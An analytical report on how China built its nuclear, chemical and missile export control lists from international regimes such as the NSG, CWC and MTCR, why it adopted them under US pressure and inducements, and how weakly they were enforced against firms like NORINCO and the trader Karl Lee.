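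Cupitt and Murayama point out that China's defence helped the American argument for better controls. If China's leaders really had not known that a state company was supplying an enrichment plant, the existing control system was inadequate. According to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, the seller was a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation, which approved nuclear exports.

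### Two nuclear lists, without the NSG's main condition

China replaced this arrangement in three steps. In May 1997 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a circular that barred companies from supplying nuclear or nuclear-related dual-use goods to facilities outside safeguards. It also barred exchanges of staff and technical data with those facilities. China then issued public regulations on nuclear exports on 10 September 1997 and regulations on dual-use nuclear goods in June 1998.

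Under the September regulations, only companies designated by the State Council may export nuclear goods. The exporter applies to the China Atomic Energy Agency with its contract and a certificate naming the end user. The agency has 15 days to report, then passes applications for nuclear material to the defence industry commission and those for equipment to the foreign trade ministry. If a sale involves national security or foreign policy, the foreign ministry and the State Council may also examine it, with no time limit. The buyer's government must promise to use the goods peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards on them, and not pass them on without Chinese consent.

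The circular had come with a preliminary list taken from the Zangger Committee, an informal group of nuclear exporters that is separate from the NSG and tied to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty lets its members export nuclear material and specially designed equipment only under safeguards, but it does not specify which equipment. The committee therefore keeps a "trigger list" of goods whose export requires safeguards. Cupitt and Murayama say that the September list matched the committee's, while Medeiros says that it virtually matched the NSG's trigger list. Both can be right, because the two lists cover largely the same goods.

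The June 1998 list clearly came from the NSG, because it reproduced the group's second list, which covers dual-use goods and has no counterpart in the Zangger Committee. Chinese officials seem to have treated the NSG's text as the authority. According to one of Cupitt and Murayama's sources, customs officers who had stopped some machine tools asked the trade ministry whether the NSG list covered them, which it did not. Cupitt and Murayama found little sign that the nuclear agency had consulted widely in drawing up the lists, and thought it might just have matched them to the foreign ones. One attraction for a government of following a regime's list from outside is that the members have already done the technical work.

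Medeiros finds that the 1998 regulations went beyond NSG requirements by including a catch-all clause, which lets the government stop any export, listed or not, without defining what triggers this power. But Chinese officials still told Cupitt and Murayama that they distrusted catch-all controls, which they saw as a tool of American foreign policy, and said only that the current rules might allow them. Xu lists a catch-all principle among China's additions to its nuclear rules in 2006 and 2007. The 1998 clause probably let officials intervene but did not yet require exporters to report suspicious orders.

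China left out the NSG's most important condition of supply. Since 1992 the group's members have required full-scope safeguards, meaning that a buyer without nuclear weapons status under the NPT must accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities. China required inspections only for the goods it supplied. If a country had a power reactor under inspection and an enrichment plant closed to inspectors, NSG members could not sell nuclear equipment to either, but a Chinese company could supply the reactor as long as nothing went to the enrichment plant.

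Pakistan had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and Cupitt and Murayama conclude that requiring them would have strained China's relations with it. They use this to explain why China joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October 1997 but stayed out of the NSG. Only the NSG made its members require such safeguards from buyers. China added this requirement to its own regulations only in 2006, after joining the NSG. Until then it controlled nearly the same goods as the group's members but could sell them to buyers whom the members had to refuse.

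### Chemicals from a treaty and from a "cartel"

The chemical rules began with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which China signed in January 1993. The convention bans chemical weapons, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules and requires its members to control trade in them. China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995 and the list of those chemicals in June 1996. The list's first three categories (chemicals usable as weapons, their precursors and the main raw materials for making them) generally correspond to the three schedules. The fourth category covers a wider class of organic chemicals that the convention also defines.

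China had at least 2,000 chemical companies, and many of their managers did not see how their products could contribute to weapons. The regulations dealt with this partly by keeping a monopoly on exports of the listed chemicals, which in practice only two trading companies, one of them the giant SINOCHEM, could legally sell abroad. An exporter needed a guarantee from the buyer's government that the chemicals would not be used in weapons or re-exported to a third country. For chemicals in the first category, the State Council itself had to approve the sale.

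Parts of the 1995 text were vague, and in March 1997 China added a supplement with more detailed rules. On 25 April it deposited its ratification of the CWC, four days before the convention took effect. Medeiros writes that the supplement cleared the way for ratification. But by his dates, the legislature had already approved the treaty in December 1996, so the supplement can only have cleared the way for the deposit.

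In June 1998 China added to its export controls ten chemicals that the Australia Group lists but the CWC does not. China had for years described the group as a discriminatory cartel of suppliers, and it still did not want to join. It adopted only part of the group's list in 1998 and added dozens more chemicals in 2002. The office that implements the CWC in China licensed the ten alongside the chemicals that the treaty required China to control.

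### A treaty with instructions and a treaty without

Medeiros argues that the more precisely a treaty spelled out export controls, the faster China responded. The CWC names the chemicals and requires its members to regulate them. China published regulations within three years of signing and had the supplement in place before the convention bound it. The NPT sets a general condition on nuclear exports but does not require members to issue regulations. China joined it in March 1992 without issuing any, relied on internal controls, and took five and a half years to publish rules on nuclear equipment.

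The comparison is fair in an important respect, because China had accepted both treaties. Nearly all the Chinese officials and scholars whom Cupitt and Murayama interviewed preferred treaty-based standards to those of informal groups. That preference may explain why China stayed out of the Australia Group, but it cannot explain the gap between the two treaties, which the difference in their texts can explain.

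Two treaties are a small sample, and they differ in more than wording. China had its own reasons to want the CWC to work. Several million abandoned chemical weapons lay on its soil, most left by Japanese forces, and the convention makes the state that abandoned them responsible for destroying them. Chemical controls also did less harm to China's foreign relations, whereas strict nuclear controls affected Pakistan, a close partner. China might have moved faster on chemicals even if the two treaties had been equally precise.

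Specific treaty duties also account for only some of the measures.

| Measure | Date | Specific treaty duty | American reward or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical regulations | December 1995 | Yes, under the CWC | No specific offer reported |
| Chemical supplement | March 1997 | Yes, under the CWC | No specific offer reported |
| Circular tightening chemical controls | August 1997 | Yes, under the CWC | Sanctions in May 1997 over chemical sales to Iran |
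| Nuclear regulations | September 1997 | No, only a general condition in the NPT | Precondition for nuclear cooperation |
| Dual-use nuclear regulations | June 1998 | No | Promised for the October 1997 summit |
| Ten Australia Group chemicals | June 1998 | No | Agreed at the June 1998 summit |

The first two measures fit Medeiros's explanation, and no known American offer had much to do with them. From the middle of 1997 on, every measure followed American pressure or a bargain with the United States, and the last two went beyond what the treaties specified. Medeiros himself lists American pressure as a separate cause, along with the government's slowness in building the offices it needed and a growing belief that non-proliferation served China's own security.

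### The dormant nuclear agreement

The main American inducement was a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries had signed in July 1985. Without it, American companies could not sell China reactors or nuclear fuel. Congress let the agreement stand but passed a law that blocked exports until the President certified that China met certain conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), he had to certify that China would use American supplies peacefully, had provided more information about its non-proliferation policies, and was not in breach of an American law against nuclear trade with proliferators. After the killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and also demanded "clear and unequivocal assurances" that China was not helping other countries to acquire nuclear explosives. Neither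 Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certifications.

None of these laws required China to publish a control list, but the Clinton administration had been urging China for several years to adopt nuclear export controls and made them a precondition for certification. The two governments spent much of 1997 preparing for Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington that October. China wanted the agreement put into effect, as did Westinghouse and other American firms, which hoped to bid in a market worth as much as $50 billion. The White House wanted the agreement as the centrepiece of the summit. China issued its nuclear regulations seven weeks before the summit and joined the Zangger Committee 13 days before it. It also promised to issue dual-use regulations by the middle of 1998 and, in a confidential letter, to start no new nuclear projects in Iran.

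Many members of Congress were unconvinced. Kan reports that in June 1997 the CIA had named China as the principal supplier of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after its May 1996 pledge. The House of Representatives voted 393 to 29 to lengthen its review of any certification from 30 days to 120, but the proposal did not become law in time. Clinton made the certifications on 12 January in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998), which cites the May 1996 statement, the May 1997 circular and the September 1997 regulations as grounds. Congress let the review period run out, and cooperation could begin in March.

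The United States actually withheld this reward, which it did not do with the satellite launches it was offering for missile restraint. No American company could sell China a reactor until the President had made the required certification. The condition was easy to check, since anyone could read the regulations and compare China's control list with the NSG's. It was much harder to establish whether China had stopped helping Pakistan. The bargain was therefore better suited to getting China to adopt regulations than to changing what Chinese companies did.

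The inducement is hard to credit as the only cause, because the agreement had been pending since 1985. For most of that time, however, the offer had little force, because the United States had frozen it after Tiananmen and the conditions in the law were general. The ring-magnet affair seems to have changed this, though accounts differ on how. Chinese officials told Medeiros that it had shown them how inadequate their internal controls were. American officials told Cupitt and Murayama that it had convinced Beijing that the agreement depended on new controls. Both accounts may be true, though each reflects well on the side that gave it. Cupitt and Murayama add that China also had a domestic motive, since licensing could give the central government back some control over an economy it was decentralising.

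The American inducement explains the timing of the nuclear rules better than the NPT does, but it doesn't explain the chemical regulations of 1995. A similar bargain failed for missiles when China refused the satellite offer of March 1998, which came days after the nuclear agreement cleared Congress. The offer combined a precise demand with a large reward, but the missile list wasn't based on a treaty, and the dispute over Taiwan complicated any missile deal. American rewards seem to have worked best where China had already accepted the underlying obligation in a treaty. The dual-use nuclear list and the ten chemicals extended controls that China already had, while a missile list would have come from an arrangement it considered illegitimate.

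Several sources told Cupitt and Murayama in 1998 that China already had an unpublished missile export control list. An official said that drawing it up had been "not technically difficult", but the foreign ministry and the State Council were reportedly still discussing whether to publish it.

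## The missile regulations of August 2002 and the rules that followed them

China published its missile control list on 25 August 2002, along with a regulation of 24 articles, State Council Decree No. 361. Neither text mentions the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but China took much of the list from the regime's Annex, in places word for word. It took far less from the Guidelines, which set out when a government should refuse a licence.

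### Two routes to a licence

The decree splits missile goods between two licensing systems. CAEA's English text, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control of Missiles*, lists complete missiles, rockets and drones, and the items specially designed for them, in Part I. Exports of these goods fall under China's separate regulations on arms exports. Part II covers dual-use goods such as gyroscopes, propellant chemicals and machines for making composites. The foreign trade ministry, which later became the Ministry of Commerce, licenses civilian sales of Part II goods, while military sales fall under the arms export regulations.

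Few companies can use the arms route. Medeiros lists nine that the government had authorised to export weapons. They apply to the defence industry commission, which issues the licences without the trade ministry and also promotes the industry's interests.

Any registered company can use the dual-use route, but registration requires a record free of government penalties. For each sale, the exporter submits the contract, the technical specifications, the names of the people handling the deal, and end-user and end-use certificates. The buyer must guarantee that it will use the goods only as declared and will not pass them on without the Chinese government's consent. The ministry has 45 working days to decide and can consult other ministries and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If a sale would significantly affect state security or the public interest, the ministry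 must send it to the State Council and the Central Military Commission for approval, and the 45-day limit no longer applies.

The ministry notifies customs in writing of each licence it issues, and the exporter presents the licence at the border. Customs officers check the goods against the names and barcodes on the licence, according to Li's *Export Control Practice in China*. The ministry can suspend or revoke a licence if the buyer breaks its guarantee or a risk of proliferation appears. A company that exports without a licence faces prosecution, for example for smuggling or illegal business operations. In less serious cases, it faces a fine and the loss of its trading rights.

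The decree requires a licence for gifts, exhibitions, technical services and scientific cooperation as well as sales, so a Chinese firm would need one even to train a foreign missile plant's engineers free of charge.

The regulations cover contracts signed before they took effect, according to *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles* (Liu, 2002). A journalist reminded Liu, the Chinese official presenting the rules, that after the November 2000 promise China had tried to exclude at least one contract it had already signed. Liu answered that every relevant export had needed a licence since 22 August, whatever the date of the contract.

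### Two machines for making rocket motors

A solid-fuel rocket motor needs a case that can withstand the pressure of the burning propellant. A manufacturer can wind the case from resin-coated fibre on a filament-winding machine, or shape it from metal on a flow-forming machine, which presses rollers against a spinning tube. Suppose a Chinese machine-tool maker has an order for one of each machine.

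The first customer wants a four-axis filament-winding machine to make gas cylinders. China's list covers filament-winding machines with three or more coordinated axes, so the company registers, collects the certificates and the guarantee from its customer, and applies to the trade ministry. Officials check whether the customer really makes gas cylinders. If they suspect that it supplies a missile programme, they can refuse the licence or refer the case to higher authorities. If the customer had openly ordered the machine for military missiles, the arms regulations would have applied, and the company would have had to sell it through an authorised arms trader.

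The second customer wants a flow-forming machine, and the company knows that this customer makes motor cases for a missile that carries 700 kg over 700 km. The MTCR Annex lists flow-forming machines, so an exporter in a member state needs a licence regardless of what it knows about the buyer. China's list covers such a machine only if it was specially designed for producing rocket motor cases.

The Chinese company still needs a licence because of Article 16, the decree's catch-all clause. It applies when an exporter "knows or should know" that the buyer will use an item directly in its programme to develop missiles on the control list that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The decree does not make clear whether an unlisted item goes through the arms or the dual-use licensing route.

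If the company keeps quiet, customs is unlikely to stop the machine, because it isn't on the list and an officer has no reason to expect a licence. The authorities could prosecute the company afterwards, and the words "should know" would make it harder for the company to defend itself by claiming it had missed obvious signs. But if the buyer is a trading firm that plans to resell the machine and has no missile programme of its own, the company could argue that the clause doesn't apply. The clause also doesn't apply if the missile can carry only 300 kg, because China's list covers only missiles that can carry at least 500 kg.

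The government can also impose temporary controls on specific unlisted goods, but only with the approval of the State Council and the Central Military Commission. In urgent cases, according to Medeiros, the foreign ministry can act faster by sending companies a "red letter document" naming goods they may not export.

Article 16 gave China a catch-all clause for missile goods before the MTCR required its own members to have one. Chinese officials had distrusted such clauses as recently as 1998.

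### What China took from the Annex

China's drafters could have worked from more than one version of the Annex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Technology Control Regime* reproduces the June 1996 version. The South African Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Missile Technology and Related Items as Controlled Goods* (2002) quotes the October 1999 version, which South Africa wrote into law four months before China published its list.

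The first entry on China's list, for complete missiles, rockets and drones, is almost identical to the first item of the Annex. It has the same thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km and also covers specially designed production facilities. China copied the definitions of "technology", "development", "production" and "use" nearly verbatim. Many technical figures are the same too, such as the flow rate of valves and the shaft speed of fuel pumps, but other entries differ.

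| Item | MTCR Annex | China's list | China's control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete systems with a range of 300 km or more but a payload under 500 kg | Category II | Not listed | Looser |
| Liquid-fuel rocket engines | Total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | Storable-fuel engines with a thrust of at least 90 kN | Mostly looser |
| Rocket motor cases and interstage mechanisms | Category II | Part I, under the arms regulations | Stricter |
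| Rocket nozzles, motor insulation, hybrid motors, flow-forming machines | Category II | Not listed | Looser |
| Small jet engines | Limits on thrust and fuel consumption, or any engine designed for a listed missile | "Small and fuel efficient", without figures | Vaguer |
| Spherical aluminium powder | Particles under 200 micrometres (500 in 1996) | Particles under 500 micrometres | Stricter |
| Batch mixers for solid propellant | At least 110 litres, off-centre shaft, able to mix under vacuum | The same, without the vacuum condition | Stricter |
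| Polymers for propellant | Five | Two | Looser |

The difference for liquid-fuel engines is large. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time, so an engine with a thrust of 60 kN that burns for 60 seconds delivers 3.6 million newton-seconds. That is more than three times the Annex's limit, which puts the engine in Category I. But its thrust is below China's 90 kN threshold, so a Chinese company could sell the engine by itself without a licence unless the catch-all clause applied.

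China also left out the Annex's request that governments take account of the trade-off between range and payload. The quarrel over the M-11 was mainly about this trade-off, and in 1994 China had accepted the idea of a missile's "inherent capability". China's list covers missiles that "can be used to deliver" 500 kg over 300 km. An official could interpret those words as taking the trade-off into account, but the list doesn't require it.

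In other respects China was stricter than the regime. The regime's Category I contains only complete systems and their major subsystems. China's Part I also includes missile transporters, gravity meters and radar-absorbing coatings, so only the authorised arms traders can export these goods, even for civilian use. The regime exempts a system from Category I if nobody can separate, remove or copy the Category I part inside it. China exempts such a system from Part I only if it is also designed for civilian uses.

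The particle-size limit for aluminium powder suggests that at least the propellant entries came from an older Annex. By 1999 the regime had cut this limit from 500 micrometres to 200, so that it controlled only finer powders, and had cut the limit for magnesium and zirconium from 500 to 60. China kept 500 for all three, which makes its list stricter, though probably by accident. (The English translation gives millimetres, presumably a slip.) Use of an older Annex would also fit the reports in 1998 that China already had an unpublished missile list.

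Liu told journalists that China's list covered "a wider area than MTCR" and was stricter. He said it left out a very limited number of MTCR items because China did not have them, they had never come up, or its experts did not know exactly what they were. Liu had a point about the wider coverage. China's list includes, for example, titanium, tungsten and zinc powders, which neither version of the Annex lists as metal fuels. His explanation of the omissions may be true of some obscure propellant additives, but not of nozzles and motor insulation, which China needed for the solid-fuel missiles it had been building for years.

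### What China left out of the Guidelines

A study published by the UK government calls the 2002 regulations "roughly parallel" to the MTCR's controls. That description is fair for the control list but less so for the licensing policy.

The decree calls for "strict control" and leaves export decisions to officials, with no presumption of denial even for complete missiles. It also omits the ban on exporting complete missiles that China had promised in 1994, although China may have kept the ban as unwritten policy.

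When a journalist said that the United States wanted China to prohibit some exports outright, Liu replied that every country decided case by case and that the MTCR was "a control regime, not a prohibition regime". He added that it prohibited no item on its list. This overlooked the MTCR Guidelines, which ban the export of factories for Category I items. China lists such factories in Part I, so officials can license them. This difference matters because China had reportedly helped Pakistan to build a missile factory.

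China also asks less of the buyer. If an Annex item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the Guidelines require the buyer's government to promise that nobody will modify or copy the item without the supplier's consent. For dual-use exports, China accepts a guarantee from the "receiving party", which may be a company, and the guarantee doesn't cover copying. Liu said that for exports under the arms regulations, the exporter must supply certification documents from the recipient country.

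The decree has no equivalent of the no-undercut rule, and China could hardly have applied one without the members' denial notices. Medeiros lists the licensing criteria that China published in December 2003. They include the buyer's weapons programmes, links to terrorism, UN sanctions and the risk of diversion, but not whether another supplier has already refused the sale.

The trade ministry, together with other departments, may amend the list to keep up with changes to the Annex, but the State Council and the Central Military Commission must approve each change.

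### The autumn rules on arms, chemicals and biological items

Liu had said in August that export rules for biological goods would follow soon, along with further chemical controls. On 21 October, VOA's *China Steps Up Non-Proliferation Efforts* (2002) reported new Chinese regulations on military goods and on products that could be used in chemical and biological weapons.

The biological rules filled the largest gap. Until then, according to Liu, China regulated the domestic storage, use and transport of dangerous bacteria and viruses, but was still writing specific export controls for dual-use biological materials and equipment.

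The chemical measures added equipment and technology as well as the further Australia Group chemicals. They also made the trade ministry a second licensing office, responsible for the new chemicals and equipment, while the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention kept the chemicals it already licensed. As with missiles, the ministry had 45 days to decide on an application and could stop the export of an unlisted item if it saw a risk of proliferation.

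The 1997 arms regulations had no control list, a weakness that Medeiros says Chinese exporters exploited. The revised version added a list. It also requires a company to get approval three times for an arms sale, first for the proposal, then for the signed contract, which takes effect only once approved, and finally for the export licence. Important proposals and contracts also go to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, but the regulations don't define "important". Medeiros dates the revision to December, although VOA reported the new rules in October.

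Medeiros reports that China, which had not joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, incorporated the group's list of conventional arms but not its list of dual-use goods and technologies. He gives no item-by-item comparison, so how closely China followed the arms list remains uncertain. The omission of the dual-use list matters more, because that list covers electronics, computers, sensors and other industrial goods with conventional military uses. China controlled such goods only where they also appeared on one of its nuclear, chemical, biological or missile lists.

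Medeiros doesn't explain why China copied only half of Wassenaar's controls, but American pressure may be part of the reason. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese entities five times by early September 2002, over transfers related to ballistic missiles, chemical weapons and cruise missiles. None of these disputes was about general industrial electronics. The dual-use list would also have controlled a much larger share of China's civilian exports, with no treaty or specific American reward in return.

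### Why China published the list in August 2002

Most contemporary accounts linked the regulations to the coming summit. Jiang Zemin was due at President Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, on 25 October, exactly two months after China published the missile list. The Los Angeles Times' *China Sets Regulations for Technology Exports* described China as "bowing to a longtime U.S. demand" and noted that Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had arrived in Beijing to prepare the meeting. Gordon notes that in July a commission set up by Congress had called China a leading source of missile technology, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed such reports as groundless. China issued the autumn rules four days before the summit. It had timed its nuclear regulations similarly before the 1997 summit.

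Liu denied any connection. He said that China had published the regulations on 22 August because they were ready that day, and that experts in many fields had needed time to write such a technical list. The first claim is hard to test, and the second is less convincing if a missile list already existed in 1998 and its propellant entries were still based on an old Annex. The summit seems a good explanation for the publication date, but it doesn't explain all the work behind the list.

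Thomas Woodrow, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in *Beijing's Missile Controls* that China also hoped to launch American satellites again, and that this probably had much to do with the decision to publish before Jiang's visit. Liu's briefing gives this view some support. Asked whether China expected the United States to lift the launch ban, Liu said that launches benefited both sides and should have no conditions attached. He later recalled that the United States had made a commitment on launches in November 2000, and said countries should honour their commitments. The United States kept the ban in place after the list was published.

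The attacks of 11 September 2001 probably mattered too, although China had promised the list ten months earlier. Medeiros finds that Chinese leaders took proliferation more seriously after the attacks and wanted preventing it to become a shared interest with the United States instead of a source of quarrels. Liu said the attacks called for a "fresh look" at non-proliferation. This change in attitude could explain why China kept its promise after stalling for almost two years.

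He also gave a domestic reason, that China was moving towards a market economy and needed laws to replace administrative orders. This persuasively explains why China chose public regulations, but it explains little about their timing, because the change had been under way for two decades.

Taiwan was less of an obstacle than before. When a journalist raised American arms sales to the island, Liu repeated that there should be none, but China published the list without an American concession on arms sales. Woodrow gave the Bush administration credit for refusing to bargain over Taiwan, because he believed the Clinton administration had considered such a bargain.

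### Woodrow's doubts

Liu called the regulations a "milestone" in China's export control law, but Woodrow thought they would probably do little to stop China's sales of missile technology. Pakistan could already build missiles from Chinese designs in factories that China had helped to construct, and North Korea was taking over much of the trade. He argued that China had always made such sales mainly for political reasons and would continue whenever it saw an advantage. He also feared that North Korea and Pakistan might sell on China's behalf and take the blame.

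Woodrow's point about Pakistan is strong, because the most important transfers took place years before the decree and an export licence can't recover a factory or a blueprint. But a country with its own missile factory may still need foreign guidance parts, special steel and chemicals. The United States had sanctioned a Chinese company only a year before the decree for supplying Pakistan's missile programme, so China still had exports to control. Woodrow himself reported continuing sales to Iran and Syria.

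Woodrow also argued that Article 16 would allow the United States to sanction China itself. The United States usually punished individual Chinese companies, on what he called the fiction that they acted without the leadership's consent. But the article required state approval even for unlisted goods with a missile use, so he reasoned that every future export of this kind would "by definition" be an act of the state.

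This goes too far, because a company that ships a flow-forming machine to a missile plant without applying for a licence is breaking the law under the decree, not acting for the government. Woodrow is right about exports that the ministry has licensed, since China could no longer plausibly deny knowing about them. The public list also helps, because the United States can now check whether a suspect part is on it and ask Beijing whether it licensed the export.

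Liu maintained that China's policy had not changed. Asked whether the new rules would have stopped any earlier export, he answered that China had not previously allowed the exports it now banned. By his account, the decree put existing controls into law, and any past transfers were the work of a few violators. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, called the rules a "potentially important step" but said the measure of them would be enforcement and "a real reduction in problematic exports by Chinese entities".

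## How well China enforced the copied lists

China published no statistics on its export licences, so it was hard to judge how well it enforced the lists it had copied. In his 2005 study of the system, Medeiros could not establish how many applications the Ministry of Commerce received or refused. He also could not find out how often officials checked on foreign buyers, either before issuing a licence or after the goods arrived.

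Outsiders could count the officials who handled licences, the penalties China announced, the shipments governments said they had stopped, and the Chinese companies the United States sanctioned, but none of these counts shows how many violations occurred. A year without penalties might mean that exporters obeyed the rules or that nobody checked for violations.

### An office of eight to ten people

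Medeiros relied heavily on interviews and judged implementation (turning policy into licensing procedures and training) separately from enforcement (detecting and punishing violations). He called the available evidence "limited and based mainly on anecdotal accounts". Much of it came from officials describing their own work, but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults, so the faults they admitted are probably real.

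The commerce ministry's export control division had eight to ten employees. Most were under 40, and some were recent graduates with little interest in the subject. The equivalent American bureau employed a few hundred people, although it licensed a wider range of goods. By the ministry's count, only 150 to 200 Chinese companies had permission to export sensitive items, or about 20 for each official, which seems manageable for reviewing applications. But the ministry also had to train exporters across the country and lead investigations. Some 400,000 to 500,000 companies had the right to trade abroad, and the division had no means of watching them all, including those that never registered and could do the most damage.

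In 2004 the ministry had no computer database of past licences or foreign buyers, though it had started to build one. Suppose officials refused in March to license a sale of propellant chemicals to an Iranian trading firm, and the firm ordered the same chemicals from another Chinese supplier in September. The official handling the new application would have had to remember the refusal or find it in the files.

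Customs officers faced a similar problem. China was introducing eight-digit commodity codes that marked which items needed a licence, so that even an untrained officer could notice when a licence was missing. By the summer of 2004 about 35 percent of controlled items had a code, and officers had to recognise the rest themselves. Some codes were also too broad, so foreign companies ended up applying for licences for goods that China didn't control. At Dandong, on the North Korean border, customs had no X-ray machines and searched vehicles by hand. Chinese officials and analysts told Medeiros that corruption was also a lasting weakness.

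The ministry's checks on buyers were easy to evade. It sometimes made exporters confirm that their own customers were genuine. At other times it asked the importing country's government, whose answer was of little use if that government ran the missile programme. The ministry controlled exports, but its main task was to promote trade, and its officials asked at international meetings how they could make money from export controls. The US Commerce Department has the same two roles, so the conflict between them does not alone explain weak enforcement.

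Medeiros did find progress, mostly in implementation. The ministry held its first nationwide export control seminar in February 2003, opened detailed websites for applicants in 2004, and could consult about 240 outside technical experts. One large state company had begun auditing its export contracts and training all new employees, but Medeiros could not tell how many others had done the same.

### Tributyl phosphate for North Korea

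Tributyl phosphate is a dual-use chemical that can help extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. In December 2002, according to Kan, *The Washington Times* reported that a company in the Chinese port of Dalian had sold 20 tons of it to North Korea. The following summer, American intelligence learned of an attempt to export the chemical to North Korea and told China, which stopped the shipment. Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case public that November.

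China then set up a rapid-response team of officials from the commerce and foreign ministries, the defence industry commission, customs and the police. The government could evidently act before a ship left port if it had a specific warning. But Medeiros found that it relied largely on such warnings, mainly from the United States and Britain and perhaps also from Israel. He thought Chinese agencies had probably started some investigations on their own information, but he could not confirm any.

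Chinese officials could apparently detect some illicit activity without being tipped off. A Pakistani diplomat recalled that in 2002 they complained that A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, was in China bribing people, and wanted him out. In July 2009, two months after North Korea's second nuclear test, a local newspaper reported that Chinese customs officers had seized vanadium, a metal used in alloy steel, that was being smuggled to North Korea. China had its own reasons to stop that shipment, since it did not want more nuclear powers on its borders, but it had less to fear from missile parts going to Iran.

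### Two fines and no names

On 25 May 2004 the commerce ministry announced its first public penalties under the export control rules. It had fined a trading company from Jiangsu province and a chemical producer from Shandong province for exporting items covered by the 2002 missile regulations without permission.

The size of the fines is uncertain. Medeiros puts them at "millions of renminbi (thousands of U.S. dollars)", but one million renminbi was then worth about $120,000, so the two figures cannot both be right. Fines of millions of renminbi might have hurt a small trading company, while a few thousand dollars would have been a minor expense.

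The ministry did not name the two companies. Other exporters could still learn that the government had begun to punish violations, but foreign governments could not check whether the two were among the companies they had complained about, and customers and banks could not avoid doing business with them.

These were still the only published penalties in April 2005. Officials told Medeiros that they had punished several other companies without publicity and suspended one firm's business licence, and that the police had two criminal investigations open. Medeiros thought investigators were too trusting because they tended to accept a company's account of who its customer was and what the customer wanted the goods for.

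### NORINCO, a company with the rank of a ministry

Investigators had an even harder task with companies like China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO), a large state-owned arms manufacturer. Such corporations can have the same official rank as a ministry. Medeiros doubted that commerce officials had the political backing to demand their export records or question their directors' judgement. Neither of the two fines was against such a company.

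The United States sanctioned NORINCO seven times between May 2003 and December 2005, mostly over transfers to Iran. In September 2003 it found that the company had contributed substantially to a missile programme in a country it did not name, and banned imports of NORINCO's products for two years. Under the American rule for non-market economies, the ban could also have covered other Chinese goods worth an estimated $12 billion. President George W. Bush waived that part for a year at first, then permanently in March 2007.

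By 2006 NORINCO and other sanctioned state companies were seeking American training in export controls, including from the University of Georgia. They set up internal compliance programmes with help from China's foreign and commerce ministries, and in December 2008 NORINCO's president signed a public commitment to follow the rules. Kan concludes that the sanctions worked, because they hurt the companies' business. NORINCO does not appear again in Kan's record of sanctions, which runs to the end of 2014.

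The conclusion is plausible for missile goods, though NORINCO may also have become more careful about hiding its sales. Its compliance programme did not cover everything it sold. In July 2011, NORINCO and two other Chinese state companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite UN sanctions. If NORINCO did comply better on missile goods, the known pressure to do so came from the US government rather than Chinese prosecutors.

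### Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, a trader also known as Karl Lee, had no comparable American business to lose. The United States sanctioned him and his companies, several of them based in Dalian, 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile-related sales to Iran. He kept trading under new names. His main company, LIMMT, also operated as Dalian Sunny Industries, and by 2014 the US Treasury had identified eight more front companies, including a carbon and graphite manufacturer.

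New York State indicted him in 2009. On 29 April 2014 the Justice Department unsealed a federal indictment, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. China did not arrest him, although foreign reporters had managed to contact him. That spring a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives said that China had made little apparent effort to respond to his activities.

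The Chinese authorities could therefore have found him, and on paper China's rules would have allowed them to prosecute him. The public record doesn't show which of his shipments contained items on China's list. But the 2002 catch-all clause could have covered unlisted goods too, since after several rounds of American sanctions he could hardly have claimed not to know what his customers wanted them for. A Chinese court would still have needed evidence of particular sales, and some of that evidence may have rested on intelligence that the United States would not release.

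### Counting American sanctions

Kan's table of US sanctions is the closest thing to a continuous record of Chinese transfers after August 2002. Each entry is one legal action, which may name a single trader or a dozen companies. A May 2026 Congressional Research Service update lists examples from recent years.

| Period | Actions | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 to October 2008 | 15 | 13 named at least one large state-owned arms or aerospace company |
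| February 2009 to December 2014 | 18 | 11 named Karl Lee or his companies |
| June 2023 to May 2025 (examples) | 8 | Suppliers to Iran (four) and Pakistan (four) |

The number of US sanctions actions hardly changed between the first two periods, but the targets did. The United States mostly sanctioned state companies until 2008 and one man from 2009 to 2014. The other seven actions in the second period largely concerned other matters, such as gasoline for Iran, a Chinese bank, American paint for a Pakistani reactor and North Korean officials working in China.

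The number of sanctions can overstate how often Chinese exporters broke Chinese law. On two dates the United States sanctioned Lee's companies under two laws at once, and the table counts each action separately. Several of the US laws also cover goods that are on no control list but could help a missile programme. In 2009 the State Department was reportedly worried that another trader, Q. C. Chen, had arranged to sell Iran a test chamber that the MTCR did not control but that could be used to test missile parts. Unless the catch-all clause applied, such a sale might lead to sanctions without having needed a Chinese licence.

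They can also miss violations, because the United States must detect a transfer, be willing to reveal what it knows, and decide that a penalty is worth the diplomatic and commercial damage. Whether it imposes a penalty also depends on the recipient. Nine of the 15 actions up to 2008 relied on a law that Congress wrote for Iran and later extended to Syria and North Korea. No missile sanction in the table from 2002 to 2014 names Pakistan as the buyer, although some leave the country unnamed. Yet US intelligence reported that Chinese suppliers were still helping Pakistan's missile programme in 2003 and in 2011. Pakistan was then an important partner in the American campaign against terrorism, which may explain the gap.

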